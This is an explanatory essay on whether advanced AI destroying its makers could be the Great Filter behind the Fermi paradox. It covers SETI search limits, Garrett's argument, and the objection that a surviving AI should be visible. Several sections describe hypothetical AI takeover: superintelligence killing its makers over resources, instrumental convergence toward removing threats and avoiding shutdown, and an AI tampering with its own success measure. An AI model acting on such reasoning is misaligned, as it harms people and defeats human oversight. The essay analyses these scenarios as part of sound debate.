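# Does building AI destroy civilisations? Artificial intelligence as an explanation of the Fermi paradox

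## What is the Fermi question, and what is a Great Filter?

The Fermi question, better known as the Fermi paradox, is why humanity sees no other civilisations when there have been so many stars and so much time for them to arise. The Milky Way holds between 200 and 400 billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun, yet nobody has found a signal, spacecraft or structure made by another species. One newer answer is that civilisations tend to destroy themselves when they build advanced artificial intelligence. Whether that answer works depends largely on which kinds of evidence are missing and how much of the sky people have searched.

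### From a lunch to an argument

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi was walking to lunch at Los Alamos National Laboratory with three colleagues, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, and they were talking about flying saucers and faster-than-light travel. After the conversation had moved on, Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was. His colleagues later disagreed about his exact words and about what he said next. York recalled a series of estimates implying that aliens should have visited long ago and many times over, while Teller recalled little more than a remark about how far away other living beings might be. Fermi published nothing on the subject, and Robert Gray, who objects to the word "paradox", has argued that Fermi was doubting interstellar travel rather than the existence of aliens.

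The argument now named after Fermi owes more to Michael Hart, who set it out in 1975. Hart started from what he called Fact A, that there are no aliens on Earth now. A population that kept growing and sending ships to neighbouring stars could fill the Galaxy in about 5 to 50 million years, even with slow ships, and the Galaxy is more than ten billion years old. Hart sorted the possible explanations into four kinds (travel is impossible, aliens choose not to come, they have not had time to get here, or they came and left) and concluded that humanity is the first civilisation in the Galaxy.

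Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) point out in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* that Fact A is surprising only if any visit would have led to permanent settlement of the Earth. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) Humans can cross their own planet in days, yet most spots on it still show no obvious sign of them. If we instead take Fact A to mean that there are no alien machines anywhere in the Solar System, it becomes quite uncertain, because hardly anyone has looked.

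### The Drake equation

The astronomer Frank Drake had proposed a way of organising the guesswork in 1961. His equation gives N, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way whose signals a distant observer could detect at present:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- R* is the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year.
- fp is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- ne is the number of planets in each such system with conditions suitable for life.
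- fl is the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears.
- fi is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence appears.
- fc is the fraction of intelligent species whose technology sends detectable signals into space.
- L is the number of years for which such a civilisation remains detectable.

The first six factors multiply to give the number of new detectable civilisations per year. Multiplying that rate by L, the average time they last, gives the number that exist at once. If one appears every hundred years, the Galaxy holds two at a time on average if each lasts two hundred years, and ten thousand if each lasts a million. Self-destruction would reduce L, which the astronomer Michael Garrett put at 100 to 200 years when he proposed AI as the cause.

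Astronomers have now measured the first three factors. The later ones are still guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. At the first scientific meeting on the subject, estimates ranged from a thousand to a hundred million civilisations.

### Hanson's chain of steps

In an essay he finished in 1998, the economist Robin Hanson listed the steps that lead from a lifeless planet to a civilisation that visibly spreads through space. Nobody sees such a civilisation, so there must be at least one step that almost nothing gets past. Hanson called whatever makes the whole passage so unlikely the Great Filter.

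The chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances of each step, so several moderate obstacles can together make it very small. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, give an example with eleven steps. Nine are biological, such as the origin of life, complex cells and many-celled bodies. The other two are a suitable star and planet to begin with, and a civilisation that does not destroy itself. If each step has a 1% chance, the chance of completing all eleven is 10^-22. The observable universe contains about 10^22 stars, so one should expect about one spreading civilisation in all of it, and the silence needs no further explanation.

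The 1% for the biological steps comes from a simple model of trial and error. Suppose a step typically takes a time 1/f. The chance that it happens within a time t is then 1 − exp(−ft), which is close to ft when ft is small. A step that would typically take 30 billion years, but has only 0.3 billion available, succeeds with a chance of about 0.01. When every step is hard, meaning that ft is small, the probability density for completing all of them at any particular set of times is the product of the f values, so it doesn't depend on how the steps divide up the available time. Among the rare planets that succeed, all the hard steps therefore take about equally long on average, even the nearly impossible ones, so we can't infer how hard one of these steps was from how long it took on Earth.

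Wilman and colleagues remark that "filter" is something of a misnomer in this example, because the obstacle is a series of steps that mostly take longer than the age of the universe, rather than a single barrier.

An early filter acts before a planet reaches humanity's present stage, and a late filter acts after it. The usual candidate for an early filter is the rarity of life itself, and AI is a candidate for a late one. If the filter is early, few planets get as far as Earth has, but those that do face no great obstacle afterwards, so astronomers should find technosignatures (observable traces of technology) as well as chemical traces of simpler life. If the filter is late, planets with life should be common, but technology should be rare or too short-lived to detect. There may also be both an early and a late filter, of similar severity.

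Finding no signs of life does not let us decide between them. It fits an early filter, but Wilman and colleagues note that we would also find none if the galaxy were full of life that telescopes cannot detect.

### What astronomers have searched

Most radio searches look for narrowband signals, whose power is concentrated in a band about a hertz wide. No known natural process produces signals this narrow. One of the narrowest natural features, a line from hydroxyl molecules in space, is 550 hertz wide, according to *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (Czech, MacMahon and colleagues, 2026).

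Breakthrough Listen, the largest programme of this kind, began in July 2015 with a commitment of $100 million over ten years. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) reports that its early surveys at the Green Bank telescope in West Virginia covered 692 nearby stars and then 1,327. Since mid-2022 the programme has also used data from MeerKAT, an array of 64 dishes in South Africa, while other astronomers use the array for their own work. It has made more than 1.2 million pointings this way, including repeat visits, and adds about 29,000 new stars a month at 290 seconds each. One signal stood out in the ten years. It appeared in data from a telescope aimed at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, and was the first to pass every check the team then had. The team later found signals of the same shape in observations of other parts of the sky and concluded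 that the source was human.

A search that finds no signal still sets an upper limit on how common transmitters are. Margot (2026) searched more than 70,000 stars over ten years and, in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, concludes with 95% confidence that fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light years host a transmitter that his search could detect. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) counts both the stars Breakthrough Listen aimed at and those that happened to lie in the same field of view, about 6.2 million according to a model of the Galaxy. Its limit is roughly one system in 100,000 within about 8,000 light years, if the transmitter is on nearly all the time.

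These figures still allow for many transmitters. In a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, 6.3 in 100,000 would be about six million. Both limits apply only above 5 × 10^16 watts of "equivalent isotropic" power, meaning the power a transmitter would need to produce the same signal if it radiated equally in all directions. A dish with a narrow beam needs much less power, but the beam has to point at Earth.

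Ordinary leakage is harder to detect. Human transmitters increasingly spread their power over wide bands, and narrowband searches miss such signals. In *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, Croft (2026) therefore looked for excess broadband emission from stars within about 330 light years. He found 51 secure matches between a star and a radio source. Fifty of the stars belong to known classes of natural emitters, and the remaining source is not at the position of its matched star. The survey could have detected steady emission of about 4 × 10^8 watts per hertz from a typical star in the sample. Croft cites an estimate that the whole Earth now leaks about 400 watts per hertz, a million times less.

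By 2018, large radio programmes had examined only a tiny part of the possible search space. Wright and colleagues modelled that space with eight dimensions, including position, frequency, sensitivity, bandwidth and the time at which a signal arrives. They compared the part examined to a hot tub or a small swimming pool of water out of all the Earth's oceans. A 2010 estimate by the astronomer Jill Tarter and colleagues was lower still. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) converts it to between 0.07 millilitres and 2,100 litres of ocean, depending on whether a transmitter lasts a hundred years or three billion.

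Both estimates predate the MeerKAT survey. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) notes that they also give likely places no more weight than hopeless ones, even though much of the haystack may have little or no chance of containing a signal. The hot tub comparison shows that "we listened and heard nothing" is a weak premise, but it does not give the probability that a signal is out there and astronomers have missed it.

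### Waste heat and the Dyson-sphere candidates

Searches for heat do not depend on anyone transmitting. Most of the energy a civilisation uses, for whatever purpose, ends up as heat and leaves as infrared light. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for stars surrounded by swarms of artificial structures that absorb their light and re-emit it as infrared. These structures are now called Dyson spheres. The same idea works for entire galaxies. Wright and colleagues report that a 2015 search of 100,000 galaxies found none with a civilisation using more than 85% of the galaxy's starlight. This is a weak limit, as they say, because it does not rule out a civilisation that uses a tenth of its galaxy's light.

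The most extensive recent search of individual stars is Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University. In 2024 its astronomers searched about five million stars within roughly a thousand light years and found seven candidates, labelled A to G. All seven are red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars, with more infrared light than such stars should emit. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, later examined these along with three other stars, H, I and J, whose infrared signal had been too faint for the original selection. The stars turned out to be ordinary, which left the excess infrared light unexplained.

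The excess infrared seems to come from distant galaxies behind the stars. The satellite that measured it had low resolution at the relevant wavelengths, so a dusty galaxy almost exactly behind a star would merge with it into one source. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to A, B and G, and sharper radio images then showed that the one near G is the bright core of a background galaxy. There is now direct evidence for D and E from Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*. They observed both with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star, with no sign of excess infrared from the stars themselves.

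Astronomers have not examined the other candidates as closely. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked older images and found significant contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence of it for A and marginal evidence for F, H and J. Among these, only candidate I shows no obvious sign of a galaxy behind it. That does not make it a strong candidate, because D also passed this archival check and the Webb images have now explained it. Nobody has strictly ruled out a Dyson sphere at every remaining star, but none of these stars is currently good evidence for one.

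### What the silence establishes

The word "silence" thus covers observations of very unequal strength. The Solar System shows no sign of settlement. In a large sample of galaxies, none has a civilisation that captures nearly all its starlight. At most a small fraction of stars have very powerful transmitters that run constantly and whose signals reach Earth. Civilisations that leak as much radio power as Earth does today could exist around many nearby stars without our having detected them.

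Some critics conclude that there is nothing for a Great Filter to explain yet, because astronomers have barely begun to search. Wilman and colleagues reply that Hanson's chain ends with an explosion of colonies across the Galaxy, which humanity would have noticed by now, rather than with a radio signal. This reply is convincing for expansion that reaches every star and rebuilds what it finds, but less convincing for thin or temporary settlement, for the reasons that make Fact A uncertain. The puzzle is therefore mainly the absence of large-scale, lasting, visible expansion, and a radio survey that finds nothing adds little to it.

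### Three claims about AI

Discussions of AI and the Fermi question tend to run together three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Advanced AI is dangerous to a civilisation that builds it.
2. Most civilisations that build advanced AI destroy themselves with it.
3. AI is the Great Filter.

Here, the AI threshold means the period in which a civilisation first builds AI more capable than its own members. A one-in-ten chance of ruin at this threshold would make AI very dangerous, but nine in ten civilisations would still survive it. The claim that most destroy themselves requires a failure rate above one half, across species whose bodies, histories and institutions may have nothing in common with humanity's.

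Even a very high failure rate would not make AI the Great Filter, as the example with eleven steps shows. The ten steps before the danger of self-destruction have a combined chance of 10^-20, which leaves about a hundred civilisations at humanity's stage among the 10^22 stars in the observable universe. If AI destroyed ninety-nine of them, it would still explain very little of the silence, because the earlier steps had already made civilisations so rare. Without AI, all hundred might spread, but the chance that any besides humanity arose in the Milky Way would be a few in a billion.

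For AI to be the Great Filter, many civilisations must reach the AI threshold, and almost none can become visible afterwards. The first condition concerns how easily life and intelligence arise, so evidence that AI is dangerous has no bearing on it.

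## Why would building AI destroy a civilisation?

Astronomers predicted short lives for technical civilisations well before anyone blamed AI, and at first they had nuclear war in mind. In 1961 Sebastian von Hoerner published very pessimistic estimates of L, the lifetime in the Drake equation, which left few civilisations alive at any one time. Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, was more hopeful. He described two extremes, in which a civilisation either destroys itself within about a hundred years of becoming able to communicate, or learns to live with itself and may then last more than a hundred million years. His other factors in the equation gave one new civilisation every ten years, so there would be fewer than ten in the Galaxy at the first extreme and more than ten million at the second.

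Sagan thought it reasonable to suppose that at least a few per cent survive. That minority was enough to bring the average lifetime, L, to about ten million years and the number of civilisations to a million. A few very long-lived civilisations can outweigh many short-lived ones in the average, so anyone who explains the silence by self-destruction has to account for the rare survivors as well as the many that destroy themselves. Sagan and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii later brought such questions to a wide readership in *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966).

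Von Hoerner (1973), in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, showed that a modest risk of war becomes a large one when it is repeated. If weapons become obsolete every seven years, and each change to a new generation carries a 10% chance of war, then the chance that peace has held after n changes is 0.9^n, which drops below one half after about 46 years. The 10% is only an illustration, but any risk that stays constant will eventually make war likely. Von Hoerner counted self-destruction as one of several crises that technology brings on, along with overpopulation, genetic decline and stagnation.

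### Garrett's argument

Garrett (2024) makes the fullest case that AI itself destroys civilisations, in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. He assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way and build AI early in their technical history, followed by artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly surpasses its makers. He describes a danger at each stage.

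The first danger, which does not require superintelligence, is that rival groups within a civilisation turn AI into weapons to outdo one another. Automated systems make decisions very quickly, so a conflict could escalate far beyond what either side intended. If militaries have also handed real-time defence decisions to AI, this could cause a global nuclear war that destroys both the civilisation and its AI. In an article for The Conversation, Garrett adds that people readily give up power to systems that work faster than they do, and that governments are reluctant to regulate military AI because it offers them a strategic advantage.

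The second danger is superintelligence itself. Garrett expects such a system to improve too fast for any oversight to keep up, and he thinks its behaviour is unlikely to fit the interests or ethics of living beings. Keeping those beings alive takes energy and space, and a system whose purpose is efficient computation might have other uses for both. It could kill its makers quickly, for example by releasing an engineered virus. The argument requires only a conflict over resources and a large difference in ability, not hatred of the makers. Machines that merged with living beings might have a reason to preserve them, but Garrett finds this unlikely because bodies need a lot of maintenance, have limited processing power and cope badly with harsh environments.

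Garrett thinks a civilisation on several planets might survive either danger, because a disaster on one would leave the others to learn from it. But superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries. AI advances through computation and data, and can in theory help to improve itself, while spaceflight is limited by energy, materials, biology and the conditions in space. If this is true everywhere, civilisations develop superintelligence while they still live on one planet. Garrett concludes that almost all of them collapse within 100 to 200 years of becoming able to communicate across space.

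Garrett gives reasons why AI could be fatal and why it should develop faster than a civilisation can settle other planets, but he offers much less support for the claim that it destroys almost all civilisations. His main reason is that technology has never changed this fast before, so all civilisations will probably misjudge the effects. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that this "probable" is "so soaked in our own outlook". Sagan had imagined worlds whose inhabitants settle their national conflicts before inventing weapons of mass destruction, and on such a world Garrett's first danger might never arise. Advanced Science News' *Could AI be the reason we haven't encountered alien civilizations?* (2024) calls the hostile superintelligence a worst-case scenario, which may be a good reason to regulate AI but doesn't show that AI would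 destroy nearly every civilisation, as a filter must.

A nuclear war may leave nothing to see, but a superintelligence that kills its makers still exists afterwards. Garrett himself writes that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy, and *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* finds it unlikely that an AI would be aggressive enough to kill its makers and yet never expand.

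### The calculation

In the Drake equation Garrett takes about 0.1 per year for the three astronomical factors together and another 0.1 for life, intelligence and technology together. He says that the second value is highly optimistic. That gives

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

If L is between 100 and 200 years, the Galaxy would hold only one or two communicating civilisations at a time. Present telescopes, which cover a small part of the sky at once, would have very little chance of finding another.

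Garrett takes the value of L from his scenario, in which disaster strikes before a civilisation can settle other planets, and not from observations of other civilisations. In The Conversation, he gets a figure below 100 years by counting from 1960, when humans became able to send and receive interstellar signals, to 2040, his estimated date for superintelligence. He applies this expected human timetable to all civilisations.

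Garrett then points out that one or two civilisations would be consistent with the failure of the searches so far, but so would many other numbers. Margot's ten-year survey still allows about six million detectable transmitters in the Galaxy, if its limit holds throughout. In Garrett's equation, a lifetime (L) of a hundred million years gives only a million civilisations. Even with his optimistic inputs, then, the radio searches cannot distinguish a lifetime of 200 years from one of a hundred million. The absence of civilisations that span many stars, which Garrett also cites, is better evidence for some kind of filter, but it is equally strong evidence against machines that outlive their makers and spread.

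A stricter reading of the silence is that no more than one civilisation exists in the Galaxy at a time. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) uses this reading to derive an upper limit of about 5,000 years on a civilisation's lifespan. Its formula amounts to N = fL/5,000, where f is the probability that intelligent life develops on a rocky planet in the habitable zone. The limit follows from setting f to 1 and requiring N to be at most 1. The same requirement in Garrett's equation gives 100 years. The fifty-fold difference comes entirely from different guesses about planets and life.

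If life or intelligence is rarer, neither limit holds. Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below his second 0.1. If the second 0.1 were instead one in a million, N would be one ten-millionth of L, so even if each civilisation lasted ten million years, there would be only one at a time on average.

Garrett has since used almost the same arithmetic to suggest that nobody needs to die at all. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, replaces L with τ, the time for which a civilisation produces signs that present human instruments could detect. Suppose its technology improves exponentially at a rate α, and is detectable only between a lower level Kmin and an upper level Kmax. Then

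τ = ln(Kmax/Kmin) / α

If the technology improves a millionfold between those levels, the logarithm is about 14. If it doubles every five years, α is about 0.14 per year, so τ is about 100 years and N is again about one. If it doubles every year, τ is about 20 years. In this version the civilisations have moved on to technology that humans can't detect, and they may last for aeons. Garrett presents this as an alternative to self-destruction, without claiming to have shown that it happens. The calculation works equally well whether civilisations survive or destroy themselves.

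### Is AI outpacing settlement?

Garrett's timing premise is easier to check, at least on Earth. In 2024 he cited predictions of superintelligence within a few decades. A year later he wrote that AI matching human abilities might exist before the end of the decade, and that the step from there to superintelligence could be extremely rapid. These forecasts concern different milestones, but they give no sign that he now expects AI to take longer. The gap he described in 2024 between progress in AI and in space settlement remains, since nobody has founded a settlement beyond Earth, let alone one that could survive without supplies from home.

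*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) lists several of the year's most ambitious space plans, which would send up computers rather than people. In March, SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced a chip factory in Texas meant to produce a terawatt of AI computing capacity a year, about fifty times world output at the time, with roughly 80% of it intended for orbit. In June, SpaceX unveiled a satellite that would carry about 120 kilowatts of computing, ahead of an application to launch up to a million of them. Ivliev stresses that these are commercial ambitions and that no one has shown the engineering will work.

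If even part of this happens, AI will have a large physical presence off the Earth before people do. That would support Garrett's claim that AI outpaces human settlement, but weaken his picture of a danger that stays on one planet. Settlement may also be the wrong threshold for the Fermi question. Ivliev argues that a civilisation can expand without settlers once its machines can build and repair industry in space by themselves. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) similarly argues that any filter that acts after a civilisation has developed self-replicating probes is irrelevant to the silence. To explain the silence, AI would therefore have to destroy its makers before such probes were launched, which could be well before anyone lived on a second planet.

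The premise is much harder to defend for other species. One with a second habitable planet close by, or with weaker gravity to escape, might find settlement far easier than humans do. AI might also make settlement happen sooner, and Garrett concedes that it is likely to be a key tool for reaching other planets. Even where AI does come first, it only follows that a civilisation faces AI while living on a single planet. How many civilisations die as a result depends on how dangerous the AI is, which we can't infer from the timing.

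### Regulation and dispersal

Garrett proposes slowing AI down through strict worldwide regulation that covers military systems too, and making a greater effort to settle other planets, which could also serve as isolated sites for testing advanced AI. He is not hopeful about regulation and says it may even be impossible to achieve, because countries have different priorities, some would bend the rules, researchers work all over the world, and the technology changes faster than the law.

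If settlement takes decades longer to achieve than superintelligence, it will not be ready when a civilisation needs it. Advanced Science News therefore doubts that it is a realistic safeguard. Settlement could help only if something else delayed AI for a long time, and the obvious candidate is regulation, which Garrett thinks may be impossible.

If a civilisation settles several planets in time, its colonies might well survive a nuclear war or an epidemic on the home planet. They would have much less protection from a hostile superintelligence, because distance is mainly an obstacle for living things. One reader who commented on the Centauri Dreams article objected that superintelligent machines would reach a colony before the colonists did, since they can withstand greater acceleration. The machines might not need to travel at all. A radio signal takes less than half an hour to get from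 Earth to Mars, so a colony that exchanges software and data with Earth is hardly isolated. Garrett wants colonies to learn from one another's failures, but this requires the kind of contact that might expose them to a hostile superintelligence.

Dispersal is thus a reasonable defence against the war that Garrett fears, but a poor one against the superintelligence. This weakness does little to help his argument, because an AI that pursued its makers to other planets could operate in space, which would make it harder to explain why nobody sees it.

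### AI that destroys itself as well

An earlier proposal avoids this difficulty because the AI does not survive either. In *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Raiden (2016) suggests that most AI with harmful goals may also be unstable. Such an AI's utility function (the rule by which it ranks outcomes) might contradict itself, or might change whenever the AI examines it. The AI might also learn that the kinds of things its goals refer to don't exist, and fail because it can't restate those goals in terms of what does exist. AI safety researchers call this last problem an ontological crisis.

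Most systems with such faults would crash or do little. A few would improve themselves rapidly and become stable as they did so. Developers who have the first kind of system and want the second will keep making changes, and Raiden worries that between the two there may be designs that can gain a great deal of power without ever becoming fully stable. Such a system could acquire very destructive technology, behave in ways that make no sense even by its own standards, and destroy itself along with the civilisation that built it.

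Raiden thinks this is a better candidate for a filter than nuclear war because it depends less on how a species behaves. A peaceful species might never threaten itself with nuclear weapons, but it would probably still want AI and could get the very difficult engineering wrong. Raiden considers the objection that such a defective system could never become powerful, and replies that humans have gained power through general reasoning despite serious flaws. This is a fair reply, but humans have been powerful and flawed for a long time without destroying themselves, so the comparison gives little reason to expect that an unstable AI would destroy itself.

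The main objection in the comments, from a user called turchin, was that an AI might launch simple self-copying probes before it failed, and these would keep spreading without it. Some of its makers might also survive and rebuild. Raiden answered that the AI might have no use for such probes, or that any probe clever enough to spread might inherit the same instability. Raiden's third suggestion was that each modification might make an unstable system more unstable, so that it finds a way to destroy itself before it can build probes.

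This last answer is the most interesting because it is a claim about the order in which AI gains abilities. The AI must become able to kill everyone before it can build one durable probe, and it must fail after gaining the first ability but before gaining the second. Such an interval may exist, since a nuclear war or an engineered disease looks easier to bring about than a machine that can travel between stars and reproduce there. Raiden doesn't estimate how long the interval lasts or how often an unstable system would fail within it. Another commenter, Coacher, complained that the hypothesis requires AI to kill its makers, to refrain from spreading, and to do both almost every time, with no good argument for any of these. The complaint is too harsh on the first two, for which Raiden at least describes a mechanism, but it is justified on the third.

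### One civilisation, partway through

Neither Garrett nor Raiden can cite a civilisation that AI has destroyed. Humanity is the only technical civilisation anyone has observed, and it is still going through the transition they describe.

In Gearhart's interview *von Hoerner on SETI* (1979), von Hoerner explained that a single example gives an estimate of the average, namely the example itself, but no estimate of the error. The assumption that humans are typical therefore has the best chance of being right, but we have no idea how wrong it may be. He had noted in 1973 that our example is also biased, because only someone on a planet can ask whether planets are common. The same bias applies to survival, since only a civilisation that still exists can count the dangers it has survived.

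There is not even one example of a civilisation's full lifespan. Sagan remarked that Earth is not one, "fortunately for us", because its technical civilisation has not ended. Von Hoerner, who used a lifetime of 100,000 years in his calculations, called that figure "just a free guess" for the same reason. The failure rate at the AI threshold has not been observed either. It would be the number of civilisations that failed divided by the number that completed the transition, whether they survived or failed, and so far both observed numbers are zero.

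Humanity's own outcome would be weak evidence of how often AI destroys civilisations. If humanity survives, the failure rate must be below 100%, but it could still be 99%. If humanity fails, most other civilisations could still succeed. Research on today's AI can show how human-built systems go wrong and how well particular safeguards work, but it provides no data on the societies, machines or safeguards of other species.

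Extrapolating from the middle of a rapid change is also risky. In the same 1973 paper, von Hoerner fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population figures. The fit was very close, with no sign that growth was levelling off, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. He concluded that something would have to change drastically before then. The growth rate did fall, and the population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Garrett's estimate of L extrapolates from a much shorter record, a few decades of progress in AI on one planet, to every civilisation in the Galaxy.

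## Would an AI that destroyed its makers leave the sky silent?

A superintelligence that outlived its makers would have their factories and rockets, use them better than they did, and have nobody left to stop it from leaving the planet. Anyone who uses AI to explain why we see no aliens therefore also has to explain why we see no sign of the AIs.

Robin Hanson raised this problem while arguing that humanity must expect a substantial chance of some future disaster. He added in brackets that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". (An "unfriendly" AI then meant one whose goals turn out to be bad for its makers.) Lewis (2015) developed the remark into an argument in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. He had first posted it on LessWrong in 2012, and he refers readers to a much more detailed article that Katja Grace had written a couple of years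 before that.

The Great Filter applies to anything that could expand through space, whether it is biological or a machine. A successor AI, meaning one that keeps acting after its makers have died or lost control, has passed the filter if it spreads. If such AIs had destroyed many civilisations, we should see some of them at work among the stars, or one should have reached Earth, in which case we would not be here to observe it.

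Lewis concludes that two beliefs which often go together count against each other. If many civilisations reach humanity's stage and then fail, few of those failures can have produced an expanding AI, because we see none. If expanding AI destroys most civilisations at our stage, then few civilisations can have got this far, and the main filter is early. Lewis adds that AI may still be very dangerous if intelligent life is rare to begin with.

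Armstrong (2014) argues in *The Great Filter is early or AI is hard* that AI, once it exists, could "easily" (his quotation marks) colonise the universe, so the filter must come before anyone can build AI. If AI is easy to build, humanity might have built it already or be about to, so the filter must lie in our past.

This is a problem for Garrett, who thinks that AI is not at all hard to build and that superintelligence may be only decades away. If he is right about that, Armstrong's reasoning puts the filter behind us, and AI cannot explain the silent sky. The weak point in Armstrong's reasoning is the word "could", which several commenters on his post questioned. Some doubted that an AI would want to colonise anything, and others doubted that it would be able to.

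### Motive and means

The usual answer to the first doubt is that very different goals call for the same means. An AI built to prove theorems and one built to make steel would both get further with more energy and matter, and both would fail if someone switched them off. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. It suggests that we can predict some of an AI's behaviour, such as gathering resources and removing threats, without knowing its ultimate goal.

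Garrett relies on much the same reasoning when he attributes the killing to a conflict over energy and space. An AI with that motive has little reason to stay on its home planet. Earth, for example, receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that wanted more energy would find nearly all of it elsewhere. The motive Garrett uses to explain why the makers die therefore makes it hard to explain why the AI never went to the next star.

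Ivliev lists what a civilisation would need before its machines could spread without it. It would need AI that can plan and manage long operations unsupervised, robots that build and repair, and ways to turn local ice, metal and rock into supplies. It would also need factories off the planet that make at least some of the critical parts, computers that run for centuries on local energy, and a way to launch probes with a fair chance of arriving. Ivliev thinks it would be enough for the probes to copy themselves partially, supplemented by spare parts, scavenging and an occasional new launch from an established site. He guesses that humanity will have all this in 50 to 200 years, though he calls the estimate only a rule of thumb.

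Sending a probe to another star takes surprisingly little energy. Ivliev considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy, ½mv², is 4.5 × 10^13 joules, about what a small atomic bomb releases. At that speed it could reach a star 100 light years away in 10,000 years and cross the Galaxy in about ten million, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. There are roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years, so a civilisation could send a probe to each by launching one a year for 10,000 years. Together the probes would carry about as much energy as humanity now uses in seven hours. If each probe that arrived built two or three more, their number would reach between a million and a billion within a few million years.

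These figures leave out losses at launch, and they leave out braking. A probe has to shed all that energy again when it arrives, and if it does so with a rocket, the fuel will weigh far more than the probe. Nor do they show that a machine can keep working for ten thousand years. One of Armstrong's commenters thought it vanishingly unlikely that anything self-replicating would survive a trip between stars. On Earth, the commenter argued, everything that copies itself lives in a bath of materials and energy, whereas a probe in deep space has to live off what it carries for millennia. The commenter added that all but one of the craft humans had sent out of the Solar System had failed within a few decades and before reaching a hundred times the Earth's distance from the Sun. (Voyager 2 was a second exception even then.)

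Those craft were not built to last for millennia, so we can learn little from their record about what a superintelligence could build. The doubt is still reasonable, and nobody can settle it yet, but it doesn't support the claim that AI destroys civilisations. If nothing can travel between the stars and operate there, that alone explains the absence of colonies, and we would see none whether AI killed its makers or served them for a billion years.

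### Four outcomes

The objection is easier to follow if we separate what happens to the makers from what the AI does afterwards.

| | The AI expands | The AI does not expand |
|---|---|---|
| The makers survive | Visible: makers and machines spread together | Silent, if the makers stay at home too |
| The makers die | Visible: a successor AI spreads alone | Silent: the AI stays at home, breaks down or dies with them |

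Only the right-hand column fits what astronomers see. Its two outcomes are silent failures, in which neither a civilisation nor its AI ever becomes visible across interstellar distances. "Failure" here means only the failure to become visible, and in the upper cell everyone may be alive and content.

A little arithmetic shows how much the killing itself contributes. Let d be the share of civilisations that AI destroys, e the share of their successor AIs that go on to expand visibly, and s the share of surviving civilisations that do so, with or without AI. The share v of all civilisations that leave something to see is

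v = de + (1 − d)s = s − d(s − e)

The deaths therefore reduce what we should see only to the extent that successor AIs expand less often than surviving civilisations would have. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all surviving civilisations would spread and that AI kills nine civilisations in ten. If half of the successor AIs also spread, v is 50%, the same as if AI had killed nobody. If only a tenth of them spread, v falls to 14%. If 80% of them spread, because machines travel better than living things, v rises to 77%, and we should see more expansion than if AI had killed nobody.

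Evidence that AI is dangerous supports a high d. But explaining the silence also requires e to be close to zero, and a high d is not evidence that it is. Most replies to the objection are arguments that e is small. Other replies are that surviving civilisations also stay at home, or that expansion need not be visible.

### An AI with no wish to expand

The simplest reply is that an AI might have no drive to spread through space. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue this in *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, an article in Scientific American. They expect biological intelligence to last perhaps a few thousand years before machines take over, while the machines might last for billions. They don't think such long-lived machines make the Fermi paradox much harder to explain. We expect aliens to be aggressive and expansionist because natural selection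 made living things that way, but machines designed by other machines would not have gone through natural selection, so they might spend a billion years in quiet contemplation.

This is a good reason not to assume that every AI expands, but it doesn't show that practically none do, which an explanation of the silence requires. The rest of the article is also hard to reconcile with the reply. Rees and Livio suggest that machines may prefer zero gravity, especially for building massive artefacts, and that astronomers should watch for Dyson spheres. They conclude that humans will be unable to fathom the machines' motives. If so, we can hardly assume that those motives are peaceful and domestic.

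Rees and Livio are also writing about machine successors in general, which might take over gradually and with their makers' consent. An AI that destroyed its makers and left the sky silent would have to be much odder. It would have to be ruthless enough to exterminate them, then lose interest in everything beyond its planet, despite having the whole planet at its disposal and no opposition.

An AI could conceivably destroy its makers and then do nothing we could detect. If it had orders to produce a fixed number of some object, it might kill the people who could interrupt it, produce the objects and stop. Or it might learn to tamper with its own measure of success, so that it registers a perfect score and has no further use for the outside world. Instrumental convergence is weaker for goals like these, because beyond some point more resources add nothing. An AI with the goal of keeping its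 perfect score would still have reason to protect itself against breakdowns, rivals and the eventual death of its star, but it might do that with a few well-defended machines that no telescope on Earth could see.

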